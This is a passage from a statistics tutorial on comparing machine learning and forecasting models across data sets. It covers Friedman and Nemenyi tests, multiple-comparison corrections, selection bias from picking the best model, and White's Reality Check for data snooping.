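According to the manual of IMSL, a commercial library of numerical software, the F version is the ordinary analysis-of-variance F computed on the ranks, and statisticians generally consider it the best approximation. The chi-squared version measures noise by the variance that ranks would have if their order were random at every site, while the F version uses the variation left over after allowing for the models. In the example, that is 1.67 of the 12 units of within-site variation.

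For a table of this size, we can check both versions against the exact distribution. At a cut-off of 0.01, the chi-squared version rejects when the statistic is at least 9.33, which happens in 0.55 per cent of tables if the models are equal. The F version rejects when the statistic is at least 8.33, which happens in 1.2 per cent of tables and is closer to the intended 1 per cent. Further out in the tail, however, the F version gives *p*-values that are far too small. For the example, it gives *p* = 0.00005, about 30 times smaller than the exact 0.0017. With so few blocks, the exact value is easy to compute and better than either approximation.

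### The Nemenyi test and its critical difference

The Nemenyi test compares all pairs of models by their mean ranks. Two models differ significantly if the gap between their mean ranks is at least the critical difference (CD):

CD = q √( k(k + 1) / (6N) )

The square root is the standard deviation of the gap between two mean ranks when the order in every block is random. The multiplier *q* adjusts for the number of pairs. Eisinga and colleagues explain that, with many blocks, the largest gap among *k* mean ranks behaves like the range of *k* independent normal values, for which tables exist. *q* is chosen so that, when the models are equal, the largest gap exceeds the CD in only 5 per cent of studies, which limits the chance of even one false difference to 5 per cent.

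Comparing each model only with one control, such as an existing baseline, takes *k* − 1 comparisons instead of *k*(*k* − 1)/2. The Bonferroni-Dunn test uses Nemenyi's formula with a smaller *q*, taken from the normal distribution at 0.05/(*k* − 1). *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends this kind of test over Nemenyi's for comparisons with a control.

| Models, including any control | *q* for all pairs (Nemenyi) | *q* against a control (Bonferroni-Dunn) |
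|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.343 | 2.241 |
| 4 | 2.569 | 2.394 |
| 5 | 2.728 | 2.498 |
| 6 | 2.850 | 2.576 |
| 8 | 3.031 | 2.690 |
| 10 | 3.164 | 2.773 |

In the example, the CD is 2.343 × √(12/36), or 1.35. Models A and C are 1.83 apart, so they differ significantly. A and B are only 0.67 apart and B and C only 1.17, so neither pair differs significantly, even though C loses to B at all six sites. Making C the control lowers the CD to 1.29, which is still larger than the gap between B and C.

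The test doesn't separate B and C because the CD depends only on the number of models and blocks, and assumes that ranks vary as much as random ones. Under that assumption, the gap between the ranks of B and C at one site has a variance of 2. The observed gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, with a variance of 0.17. Eisinga and colleagues note that the fixed variance is typically too large when the models differ, which reduces the test's power. If A, B and C finished in the same order at every site, neighbouring models would be exactly one rank apart, and the test would still need 11 sites to separate them. With ten models in an unchanging order, it would need 184.

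The normal approximation behind the CD adds a smaller error. Eisinga and colleagues derived an exact formula for the *p*-value of a gap between two rank sums. For B and C, the normal approximation gives 0.043 but the exact value is 0.058, so this pair would not be significant at 0.05 even without correcting for the three comparisons. For A and C, the normal approximation gives 0.0015 and the exact value is 0.0006.

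Conover's test replaces the fixed variance with the leftover variation in the ranks, as the F version does. On the six-site example it gives *p* = 0.0006 for B against C, which is consistent with C's record. It also gives *p* = 0.018 for A against B, although B wins at one site in six and the margins are all 0.1. Like the Conover-Iman test for independent groups, it does not adjust for the number of pairs.

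Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, still describe the Friedman test followed by Nemenyi or Bonferroni-Dunn comparisons as the gold standard, but they warn that the Nemenyi test often misses differences when there are few data sets. With many blocks, it can find a difference between models that are nearly equal in mean rank. In forecasting, a block may be a single time series, and a study may have thousands. With three models and 10,000 series, the CD is 0.033.

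### Reading a critical difference diagram

Demšar introduced the critical difference diagram to show mean ranks and Nemenyi results together. It puts each model on an axis at its mean rank, draws the length of the CD beside the axis, and joins models with a thick bar if they are not significantly different. The six-site example gives this diagram:

```
1.0       1.5       2.0       2.5       3.0   mean rank
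|---------|---------|---------|---------|
   A             B                      C
   ===============
                 ========================
|------- CD = 1.35 --------|
```

The best model is on the left here but on the right in Demšar's own diagrams, so checking the axis first helps. A bar can join several models if the best and worst of them are less than the CD apart. Two models that share no bar, such as A and C, differ significantly.

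Model B shares one bar with A and another with C, and at least one of these bars must join models that really differ. If B performed the same as both A and C, then A and C would perform the same, which the test has rejected. There are too few data to show which bar joins the differing models. Demšar calls it statistical nonsense to say that the middle model belongs to both groups, and says the correct conclusion is that the experiment has not settled where it belongs. In this example, B has lower error than C at every site, which suggests that B is better, but the Nemenyi test does not have the power to confirm it.

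If the diagram shows comparisons with one control, it marks an interval of one CD on each side of the control's mean rank, and any model outside the interval differs significantly from the control. The diagram has no bars between the other models.

da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *GraphNetz*, provide a current example in which one bar covers everything. They compared four designs of graph neural network, which learns from data made of nodes and links, on ten tasks ranging from classifying scientific papers to predicting links in a road network. The mean ranks were 2.10 for GraphSAGE, 2.40 for GCN, 2.60 for the Graph Transformer and 2.90 for GAT. The Friedman statistic was 2.04 (*p* = 0.56), and the largest gap, 0.80, was well below the CD of 1.48. If the mean ranks stayed the same, it would take 35 tasks for that gap to become significant.

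da Costa and Modenesi conclude that headline differences between these designs dissolve under uniform testing. Their scores show something more specific. On a task involving the structure of the internet, GCN scored 0.967 and the Graph Transformer 0.598 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The designs differ a great deal on individual tasks, but no design is consistently ahead. GraphSAGE has the best mean rank although it came first on only one task, because it was second on seven others. GCN came first on four.

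The diagram also leaves out a fifth design, GIN, which ran on only two of the ten tasks and had the best score on both. The Friedman test needs a score from every model in every block, so if one is missing, the researcher must drop either the model or the block. Eisinga and colleagues' exact method can handle blocks with different numbers of models, if the gaps are part of the study's design.

### Four versions of C4.5

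Demšar's worked case shows the whole procedure on real scores. C4.5 is a program that learns decision trees. It has two main settings: *m*, the minimum number of training examples in a leaf of the tree, and *cf*, a confidence level that controls how much the program prunes the tree. Demšar compared the program with both settings fixed (*m* = 0, *cf* = 0.25), with *m* tuned, with *cf* tuned, and with both tuned. The tuning used five-fold cross-validation within the training data, trying nine values of *m* and four of *cf*. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random positive case above a random negative one. The 14 data sets were public ones with two classes, and these are the ranks:

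| Data set | C4.5 | *m* tuned | *cf* tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sample) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Breast cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Breast cancer, Wisconsin | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Contraceptive choice | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ionosphere | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Iris | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Liver disorders | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Lung cancer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Lymphography | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
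| Mushroom | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Primary tumour | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Rheumatism | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Voting | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wine | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean rank | 3.143 | 2.000 | 2.893 | 1.964 |

The Friedman statistic is 9.28, and the F version is 13 × 9.28 / (42 − 9.28), or 3.69, with 3 and 39 degrees of freedom. The cut-off at 0.05 is 2.85, so the omnibus test rejects the hypothesis that the four versions are equal. Demšar's formula does not correct for ties; with a correction, the Friedman statistic would be 10.2. The critical difference for the Nemenyi test is 2.569 × √(20/84), or 1.25. The largest gap, between the version with both settings tuned and the untuned version, is 1.18, so the test does not identify which versions differ.

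This can happen because the omnibus test uses evidence from all four versions at once. The two versions with *m* tuned have an average rank of 1.98, and the two without have 3.02. That contrast accounts for 9.0 of the Friedman statistic of 9.28, which exceeds the omnibus test's critical value of 7.81. Tuning *cf* accounts for almost nothing. A pairwise comparison uses only one version from each side of the contrast, so it has less data. On the same scale, the best and worst versions differ by 5.84, which is below the Nemenyi test's critical value of 6.60.

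When the omnibus test is significant but the Nemenyi test finds no differing pair, Demšar advises concluding only that some of the algorithms differ. This happened a few times in a thousand in his experiments. The reverse can also happen. If two of four models are far apart in average rank and the other two lie midway between them, a gap that gives a Friedman statistic of 7.0 is significant at the 5% level under the Nemenyi test but not under the omnibus test.

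At a significance level of 0.10, the critical difference is 1.12, and the untuned program is significantly worse than the version with *m* tuned and the version with both parameters tuned. The result for the version with only *cf* tuned is inconclusive. Its average rank is 0.25 from the untuned program's and 0.93 from the best version's. Both gaps are smaller than the critical difference, so a bar in the diagram connects it to each.

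A researcher who planned from the start to test only whether tuning improves on the untuned program could use Bonferroni-Dunn instead. Its critical difference at 0.05 is 1.17 (Demšar prints 1.16). Tuning both settings improves the average rank by 1.18, which is significant, while tuning *m* alone improves it by 1.14, which falls just short. Holm's stepwise procedure finds both improvements significant. Demšar concludes that tuning *m* seems to help and that the experiment found no significant benefit from tuning *cf*. The control has to be chosen before seeing the data, because picking the worst model as the control after seeing the ranks would amount to testing all the pairs.

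### Sign test and Wilcoxon signed-rank test

For two models, the Friedman test reduces to a form of the sign test, which counts wins. With many data sets, a model is significantly better at the 0.05 level if it wins on at least *N*/2 + 0.98√*N* of them. Demšar applies the test to C4.5 with and without tuning of *m*. The tuned version wins on ten data sets, loses on two and ties on two. He splits the ties, because a tie supports the null hypothesis, and counts 11 wins out of 14 as significant. That cut-off comes from the normal approximation, but the exact *p*-value for 11 wins is 0.057. If the ties are dropped instead, 10 wins out of 12 give an exact *p*-value of 0.039. His table also lists five wins out of five as significant, although the exact *p*-value is 0.0625.

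Many small wins can together show that one algorithm is better, even if none is significant on its own data set. Demšar imagines algorithm A beating algorithm B on each of 1,000 data sets, never by a significant margin. Any one of those wins could be chance, but it is implausible that all of them were. Some researchers count only the significant wins because the others may be luck, which would discard all of this evidence.

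The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences. The researcher subtracts one model's score from the other's on each data set, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks separately for the wins and for the losses. *T* is the smaller of the two sums. Exact tables cover small samples, and for larger ones

z = (T − N(N + 1)/4) / √( N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/24 )

approximately follows a normal distribution. In the comparison of the two C4.5 versions, the largest differences (0.063 on lymphography, 0.047 on rheumatism and 0.033 on contraceptive choice) all favour tuning, while the two losses are 0.008 and 0.005. The rank sums are 93 and 12. The difference is significant at 0.05 if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so the test rejects clearly, with *p* of about 0.01.

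*Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on Bayesian comparison of classifiers, notes that the signed-rank test assumes independent differences from a symmetric distribution and is miscalibrated without symmetry. The sign test does not need symmetry. If a new model wins on 15 of 30 data sets and loses on the other 15, and every win is larger than every loss, the sign test gives *p* = 1 and the signed-rank test gives *p* = 0.02. Both results are correct because the sign test checks whether one model wins more often, while the signed-rank test checks whether the differences are balanced around zero. A researcher should decide which of these matters before running either test. Ranking the differences also assumes that a difference of 0.05 means more than one of 0.01, even when they come from different data sets.

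Demšar compared these tests with the *t*-test on pairs of real algorithms, using 1,000 random samples of ten data sets from a collection of 40. The signed-rank test rejected more often than the *t*-test in almost all cases, and the sign test rejected least often. This suggests that real scores violate the *t*-test's assumptions. The experiment does not give error rates, because nobody knows which of the algorithms really are equal across all data sets.

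### The smallest possible p-value

If two models are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. With *n* blocks and no ties, there are 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs. The strongest possible result is that one model wins every time, and two patterns give it, one for each model. The exact two-sided Wilcoxon *p*-value therefore cannot be smaller than

2 / 2ⁿ

however large the wins are. The same floor applies to the sign test. With five blocks it is 0.0625, so no result can be significant at 0.05. With six blocks it is 0.031, which is enough for one planned comparison. Three models make three pairs, and multiplying by three gives 0.094. In the six-site example, both A and B beat C at every site, and each comparison reaches the floor of 0.031, but neither is significant after the correction. The Friedman test on the same data has an exact *p*-value of 0.0017.

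For ten models compared in all 45 pairs, 45 × 2 / 2ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which requires at least 11 blocks. Other numbers of models give these minimums:

| Models | Pairs | Fewest blocks for any pair to reach 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 7 | 21 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 11 |
| 20 | 190 | 13 |

Holm's procedure requires the same minimum numbers of blocks, because it applies the full correction to the smallest *p*-value. With only that many blocks, a model must win in every block to be significantly better, so a useful study needs more.

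Tests on mean ranks can give much smaller *p*-values. For one pair among *k* models, Eisinga and colleagues' exact *p*-value can be as small as 2 / (*k*(*k* − 1))ⁿ, which is 0.00004 for three models and six sites. This is how the Nemenyi test could detect a difference between A and C when the Wilcoxon test could not. These smaller values are possible because the ranks also depend on the other models in the table. C finished two places behind A at five sites only because B came between them, and whether a third model should affect the comparison of A and C is disputed.

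Da Costa and Modenesi's results for single tasks, where the blocks are ten training runs with matched seeds, show the effect of the floor. They tested the six pairs of models on each of three tasks, and ten of the 18 comparisons were significant by the Wilcoxon test. All ten have the same corrected *p*-value, 0.0117, which is six times the floor of 1/512. The paired *t*-test, which has no floor, gave corrected values from 0.0005 down to less than 0.000001 for these comparisons. Da Costa and Modenesi recommend the Wilcoxon test as the default for small samples. They also calculate that its smallest corrected value with five seeds would be 0.375, so it could never find a significant difference in a benchmark with four models and five seeds.

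## Corrections for many comparisons and the bias from picking the best model

Ten models make 45 pairs. Suppose that all ten are equally good and a researcher tests every pair at 0.05. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one Type I error would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90 per cent. This chance is the family-wise error rate. The tests are not independent, because each model appears in nine of them. If the models' mean ranks behave like independent normal values, as they roughly do with many blocks, the rate is lower but still far above 5 per cent:

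| Equally good models | Pairs | Error rate if tests were independent | Error rate for all pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 14% | 12% |
| 5 | 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 10 | 45 | 90% | 63% |

### Bonferroni, Holm and Hochberg

García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, list *p*-values that show how the main corrections differ. They scored five classifiers on 30 data sets: C4.5, naive Bayes, the rule learner CN2, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier (1-NN) and a kernel method. The Friedman statistic was 39.6, above the cut-off of 9.49. For each pair, they divided the difference in mean rank by its standard error, 0.408, and took the *p*-value from the normal distribution.

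| Pair | Gap in mean rank | *p* | Holm cut-off | Shaffer cut-off | Bergmann-Hommel adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5, kernel | 2.23 | < 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | < 0.0001 |
| Naive Bayes, kernel | 2.13 | < 0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.0083 | < 0.0001 |
| CN2, kernel | 1.22 | 0.0029 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0115 |
| C4.5, 1-NN | 1.15 | 0.0048 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.0291 |
| 1-NN, kernel | 1.08 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0319 |
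| Naive Bayes, 1-NN | 1.05 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.0319 |
| C4.5, CN2 | 1.02 | 0.0128 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0383 |
| Naive Bayes, CN2 | 0.92 | 0.0247 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.0383 |
| CN2, 1-NN | 0.13 | 0.7440 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 1 |
| C4.5, naive Bayes | 0.10 | 0.8065 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 1 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here ten, and rejects every hypothesis with a *p*-value of 0.005 or less. Four pairs of models meet this threshold. The correction is valid for any dependence between the tests, because the chance of at least one error in ten tests cannot exceed the sum of the chances of an error in each. García and Herrera call this correction the Nemenyi procedure. The Nemenyi test in the previous section uses a slightly different multiplier, which gives a critical difference of 1.11 here, and finds the same four pairs.

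Holm's procedure compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its cut-off. In this example, the first five pairs pass. The sixth, naive Bayes against 1-NN, has a *p*-value of 0.0101 and a cut-off of 0.0100, so the researcher does not reject that hypothesis or any after it.

Holm's cut-offs rise but still keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5 per cent. Suppose four of the ten hypotheses are true. By the time the procedure reaches the first true one, it has rejected at most six, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/4. The chance that any of the four true hypotheses has a *p*-value that small is at most 5 per cent. Holm's procedure therefore needs no assumptions beyond Bonferroni's, and it rejects everything that Bonferroni's does.

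Hochberg's procedure uses the same cut-offs but starts with the largest *p*-value. When it finds one that passes, it rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller *p*-values. Here it fails for the tenth through sixth pairs and passes at the fifth, so it gives the same result as Holm's. The two can differ when several *p*-values are moderately small. With two tests and *p*-values of 0.03 and 0.04, Holm's procedure compares 0.03 with 0.025 and rejects nothing, while Hochberg's compares 0.04 with 0.05 and rejects both. This extra power depends on an assumption about how the tests are related. Demšar says that Hochberg's procedure may exceed the intended error rate in some circumstances, and that its advantage over Holm's is small in practice.

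Researchers can also raise the *p*-values and leave the cut-off at 0.05, so that readers can apply their own significance level. Bonferroni's adjusted *p*-value is the original multiplied by the number of tests. Holm's method multiplies the smallest *p*-value by 10, the next by 9, and so on, and uses the previous adjusted value if the result would be lower. García and Herrera recommend reporting adjusted values. For naive Bayes against 1-NN, Holm's adjusted value is 0.0506, so readers can see that the difference only just missed significance at 0.05.

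### Using the logical links between pairs

Some combinations of pairwise hypotheses are impossible. If C4.5 differs from CN2, then naive Bayes cannot equal both of them. Five models have ten pairwise equalities. If any one is false, at least four must be false, so at most six can be true. The fewest are false when four models are the same and the fifth differs from each of them.

Shaffer's static procedure uses this fact to modify Holm's. At each step, it divides 0.05 by the largest number of hypotheses that could still be true. After the first rejection that number is 6, where Holm's procedure uses 9. It stays at 6 until the researcher has rejected five hypotheses, and then falls to 4, which is the number of true hypotheses if three of the models perform equally and the other two perform equally. The cut-off for naive Bayes against 1-NN is now 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and the difference is significant.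 C4.5 against CN2 has the same cut-off and narrowly misses it, with a *p*-value of 0.0128.

The Bergmann-Hommel procedure checks every possible grouping of the models into sets that perform equally. For each grouping, it multiplies the smallest *p*-value among the implied equalities by the number of those equalities. A pair's adjusted *p*-value is the largest such product over all the groupings in which the two models are equal. For C4.5 and CN2, the largest product comes from the grouping that puts them with naive Bayes and leaves each of the other two models on its own. This grouping implies three equalities, with *p*-values of 0.0128, 0.0247 and 0.8065. The adjusted *p*-value is three times the smallest, or 0.038, so the procedure rejects the equality of C4.5 and CN2.

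This procedure rejects eight of the ten hypotheses. C4.5 and naive Bayes form the best group, CN2 and 1-NN the middle one, and the kernel method comes last. The Bonferroni correction rejects four, which leaves CN2 in an unclear position between the best models and 1-NN.

The drawback is computing time. Five models can be grouped in 51 ways that treat at least two of them as equal, and nine models in 21,146 ways. With 27 models there are more than 10²⁰ such groupings, too many to list.

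García and Herrera also compared the procedures on repeated samples of ten data sets, drawn from a collection of 50. They varied how strongly the draw favoured data sets on which C4.5 and 1-NN differed, and counted the rejections. Bergmann-Hommel rejected the most hypotheses, followed by Shaffer, and the Bonferroni version was clearly the most conservative. This order is guaranteed, because each procedure rejects everything that the simpler ones do. The experiment therefore shows only that the gains are large enough to notice. Like Demšar's similar experiment, it gives no error rates.

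They advise against the Nemenyi test, accept Holm's procedure when there are many data sets relative to the number of classifiers, and strongly encourage Shaffer's. They reserve Bergmann-Hommel for cases where the differences are small. Choosing between these procedures after seeing the results is safe because Bergmann-Hommel rejects at least the same hypotheses as the others at the same error rate. This guarantee does not cover switching between different tests, such as Wilcoxon and the *t*-test.

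The logical links depend on what "equal" means. If two models are equal when they have the same expected mean rank, then A = B and B = C imply A = C. This can fail if "equal" means that each model is equally likely to beat the other, because winning is not always transitive, as the example of the three dice showed. Holm's procedure is therefore the safer choice for pairwise sign tests or Mann-Whitney tests.

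### False discovery rate

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false differences among those that a researcher declares. Controlling it at 5 per cent allows some errors as long as they are a small part of the list. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is different from Hochberg's. It compares the *k*-th smallest of *m* *p*-values with a cut-off of *k* × 0.05/*m*. It then finds the largest *p*-value at or below its cut-off and rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller *p*-values. In the classifier example, the eighth *p*-value, 0.0247, is the largest that meets its cut-off, which is 0.04, so the procedure rejects eight hypotheses.

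Demšar considers this approach less suitable for comparing learning algorithms because the researcher must decide what false discovery rate is acceptable. Another problem is that each clear difference in the list loosens the cut-off for the doubtful ones. Without the kernel method, the comparison of naive Bayes with CN2 would rank fourth of six, with a cut-off of 0.033. Including the kernel method, which loses to every other model, raises the cut-off to 0.04, although it provides no evidence about the difference between naive Bayes and CN2.

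False discovery rate control fits screening better. Suppose a hydrologist tests whether a new model beats the old one at each of 500 gauges, to choose gauges for closer study. If 60 gauges pass at a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, about three are likely to be mistakes, which the closer study can find. Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.0001 would miss many of the real improvements.

### Whether an omnibus test is necessary

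Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures limit the family-wise error rate without an omnibus test, so a researcher who plans to compare pairs can start with them. Requiring a significant Friedman test first does not raise the error rate, but it can hide a real pairwise difference, as in the four-model case of the previous section, where the Nemenyi test rejected and the omnibus test did not.

The omnibus test does matter for Fisher's least-significant-difference method, which runs uncorrected pairwise tests only after a significant omnibus result. With three models, this keeps the chance of any false rejection to at most 5 per cent. If all three are equal, the omnibus test is significant in only 5 per cent of studies. If two are equal and one differs, only one pairwise test can produce a false rejection, and its error rate is 5 per cent.

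In the six-site example, C is significantly worse than both A and B under Fisher's rule. The Friedman test rejects its null hypothesis, and the Wilcoxon *p*-values for C against A and C against B are both 0.031, below the 0.05 cut-off (A against B gives 0.22). Bonferroni's, Holm's and Shaffer's procedures reject nothing, because 0.031 is above their starting cut-off of 0.05/3.

With four or more models, the protection fails for the same reason as in Conover and Iman's procedure. One poor model can make the omnibus test significant, and the equal models are then compared without a correction. The chance of at least one false difference is then 12 per cent among three equal models and about 57 per cent among nine.

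### Metrics, horizons and subsets

Corrections usually cover the pairs of models in one score table, but a study often has many tables. Five models make ten pairs, so scoring them with three error measures at four forecast horizons gives 120 tests and a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0004. The Wilcoxon test can reach that cut-off only with at least 13 sites, compared with nine for one table. The number of tests also multiplies when a researcher repeats them for each region or hyperparameter setting.

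Which tests to correct for depends on the claim. If the claim is that model A beats model B at every one of four horizons, all four tests must be significant at 0.05, and no correction is needed. If the claim is that A beats B at some horizon, the researcher has four chances to find a significant result and should correct for all four tests. The researcher can also choose one error measure and one horizon as the main comparison before seeing the results, and report the rest without significance tests. Bonferroni is unnecessarily conservative for several measures of the same forecasts, because measures such as RMSE and mean absolute error tend to give similar results.

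*Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark from June 2026, compares 27 methods on 142 tabular data sets. The methods are 11 models with default settings, eight of those models with tuned settings, and the same eight with tuning and ensembling, which combines several tuned versions of a model. For each data set, the researchers rescaled the errors so that the best method scored 0 and the worst 1. The Friedman statistic was 1,374.9 with 26 degrees of freedom, which is very strong evidence that the methods differ.

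They then ran Wilcoxon tests on all 351 pairs with Holm's correction, and 260 were significant, or 74 per cent (the paper prints 74.6, but 260/351 is 74.1). Some pairs compare two versions of the same model, so the share describes this collection of methods and not tabular models in general. TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT did not run on the 22 data sets with more than 100,000 training rows, so the researchers used the score of a default random forest in their place. On those data sets, a test between these two models therefore compares random forest scores with each other.

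They also repeated the whole analysis on 11 subsets of the data sets, such as small ones or ones with text, which added 3,861 tests, 1,960 of them significant. The correction covers the 351 pairs in each subset but not the number of subsets. Each analysis has at most a 5 per cent chance of containing a false difference, but for all 12 analyses together the chance could be as high as 60 per cent. A few errors would hardly affect the overall results, but they would matter to someone who chose a model because of one significant pair in one subset.

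The subsets vary greatly in how many pairs they can separate:

| Subset | Data sets | Significant pairs out of 351 |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 103 | 265 |
| Splits by time | 21 | 154 |
| Splits by group | 18 | 18 |
| Data with text | 16 | 85 |

*Beyond IID* links the low number of significant pairs for grouped data, where the test rows come from groups absent from training, to the small number of data sets. That can only be part of the reason, because the text subset has fewer data sets but almost five times as many significant pairs. The ranking of the methods probably varies more across the grouped data sets.

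The same paper uses the Kruskal-Wallis test to check whether the error of pretrained tabular models depends on the size of the data set. It divides the 142 data sets into four size classes. The test suits this design because each data set belongs to only one class, so the groups are independent and there are no blocks. *H* was 30.6 with 3 degrees of freedom. Mann-Whitney tests, with Holm's correction for six pairs, found a difference between the largest class and each of the other three, but none among those three.

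### The best model looks better than it is

Correcting the *p*-values does not remove the upward bias in the best model's score. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and a researcher scores them on 1,000 test cases. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.26 percentage points. If the errors are independent and approximately normal, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 81.9 per cent. This bias arises even when every model is measured correctly, because picking the highest score favours models whose random error happened to be positive.

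| Equally good models | Average excess of the best, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Models that share a test set usually find the same cases hard, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores halves the bias, and the best of the ten would appear to have an accuracy of 81.0 per cent. Tuning causes the same bias, because every hyperparameter setting is another candidate.

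The simplest remedy is to choose the model on one set of data and score only the chosen model on a fresh test set. Its errors on the new cases played no part in the choice, so its score there is unbiased. If the researcher dislikes the result and scores another model on the same test set, that set becomes part of the selection and the score is no longer unbiased.

*4Cast Lab* (2026) describes open-source forecasting software that separates model selection from final evaluation. The program runs a cross-validation search for each algorithm on its own, selects the model with the best average validation score, and uses the test set once, to evaluate that model.

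When data are too scarce to set some aside, nested cross-validation does the same job with two loops. In each round of the outer loop, the researcher holds back one fold and splits the remaining data into inner folds to choose the settings. The researcher then retrains the model with those settings on all the data except the held-back fold and scores it on that fold. With ten outer folds, five inner folds and 25 candidate settings, one model needs 1,250 training runs to choose the settings and ten more for the scores. Each outer fold may end up with different settings, so the average score describes the whole procedure, including the tuning, rather than one trained model.

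*Beyond IID* follows this pattern, with 25 random settings for each tuned model. For data sets with at most 500 training rows, it also compares eight-fold inner cross-validation with five-fold inner cross-validation repeated five times. The repeated version, which averages out more of the noise in choosing settings, gave better test scores for all four models in that experiment.

Nested validation removes the bias from tuning each model, but not the bias from choosing the best model on a leaderboard by its outer score. When 27 methods are compared, the highest noisy score tends to overstate the winner's performance, so an unbiased estimate for the winner needs data not used in the ranking.

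### Testing whether the best model beats a baseline

Researchers who have tried many models on one dataset often want to know only whether the best one beats a simple baseline. Testing only that model against the baseline ignores the fact that it was selected from many. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) gives a test that accounts for this selection. It is aimed at time series, where there is often only one history and no way to collect another. The null hypothesis is that none of the models has a lower expected loss than the baseline.

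At each time, the researcher subtracts model *k*'s loss from the baseline's, so a positive difference favours the model. Call the average over *n* forecasts *f*ₖ. The test statistic is the largest of these averages, scaled by the number of forecasts:

V = max over k of √n × fₖ

To find out how large *V* would be by luck alone, the researcher uses the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the data in hand. Each bootstrap sample is a list of *n* times drawn with replacement. Because neighbouring forecasts depend on each other, White draws blocks of consecutive times with random lengths, not single times. All the models use the same list, so the bootstrap sample keeps the correlations between them. For each model, the researcher computes the average difference in the new sample, *f*ₖ\*, and subtracts the original average:

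V\* = max over k of √n × (fₖ\* − fₖ)

Subtracting *f*ₖ removes each model's apparent advantage, so *V*\* shows how good the best model looks when every model is exactly as good as the baseline. After 500 or 1,000 bootstrap samples, the *p*-value is the share of *V*\* values larger than *V*.

White tried this on forecasts of daily returns for the S&P 500 share index. White built all 3,654 linear models that use three of 29 indicators of the kind traders use, and compared them with a constant forecast on 758 days. The best model predicted the direction of the market correctly on 54.7 per cent of days, against 50.8 per cent for the baseline. Its *p*-value was 0.0036 when tested as if it were the only model, and 0.20 with the Reality Check. For squared error, the corresponding *p*-values were 0.11 and 0.37.

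A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied 0.0036 by 3,654, giving a *p*-value capped at 1. The Reality Check is less severe because many of the models share indicators and make nearly the same forecasts. Its *p*-value of 0.20 is about what one would get by adjusting 0.0036 for 63 independent attempts.

The Reality Check loses power when the search includes poor models. *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability* (2020) explains that White takes the critical value from the least favourable case, in which every model is as good as the baseline. A very bad model with erratic forecasts can therefore produce large values of *V*\*, even though it had no chance of being the best.

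Hansen's test of superior predictive ability changes White's test in two ways. It divides each model's average difference by its standard error, so erratic models no longer dominate the maximum. It also keeps a model worse than the baseline in the bootstrap samples if it did worse by more than √(2 log log *n*) standard errors, which is 1.9 for White's 758 forecasts. *4Cast Lab* reports the *p*-value between two bounds. The upper bound is computed as if every model were equal to the baseline, and the lower one as if every model that did worse were truly that much worse. If the bounds are far apart, the result depends heavily on how one treats the poor models.

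Both tests are narrow in scope. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) points out that the Reality Check tests whether the apparent best model beats the baseline, and does not try to identify all the models that do. Romano and Wolf's extension identifies them in steps, much as Holm's procedure does. It removes the models that have passed and repeats the bootstrap with the rest. The model confidence set, another method for comparing many forecasts, needs no baseline.

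The correction also covers only the choice of model, not other choices in a study, such as the forecast horizon. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) applied Hansen's version to forecasts of call-centre calls at horizons of 1, 7 and 28 days, resampling in blocks that averaged 29 days. With one of the models as the baseline, the test found a better alternative one day ahead (*p* below 0.05) but not 28 days ahead (*p* of at least 0.1). Each horizon was tested separately, so a claim based on the most favourable one would need a further correction.

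White showed that the method also applies to models with fixed parameters scored on a hold-out set, so a researcher can use it to check a neural network whose size was chosen from many because it scored best on that set. White thought the method could plausibly extend to cross-validation but did not prove it.

Knowing how many models to include is a harder problem. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) objects that both tests assume the researcher knows this number, while modern machine learning searches are often adaptive and leave no complete list of the models tried. Each failed run influences the next, and an automated search may discard thousands of candidates without saving their forecasts. If White had kept only the winning model's forecasts, the bootstrap would have returned a p-value of 0.0036.

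## Simulations with cross-validation folds

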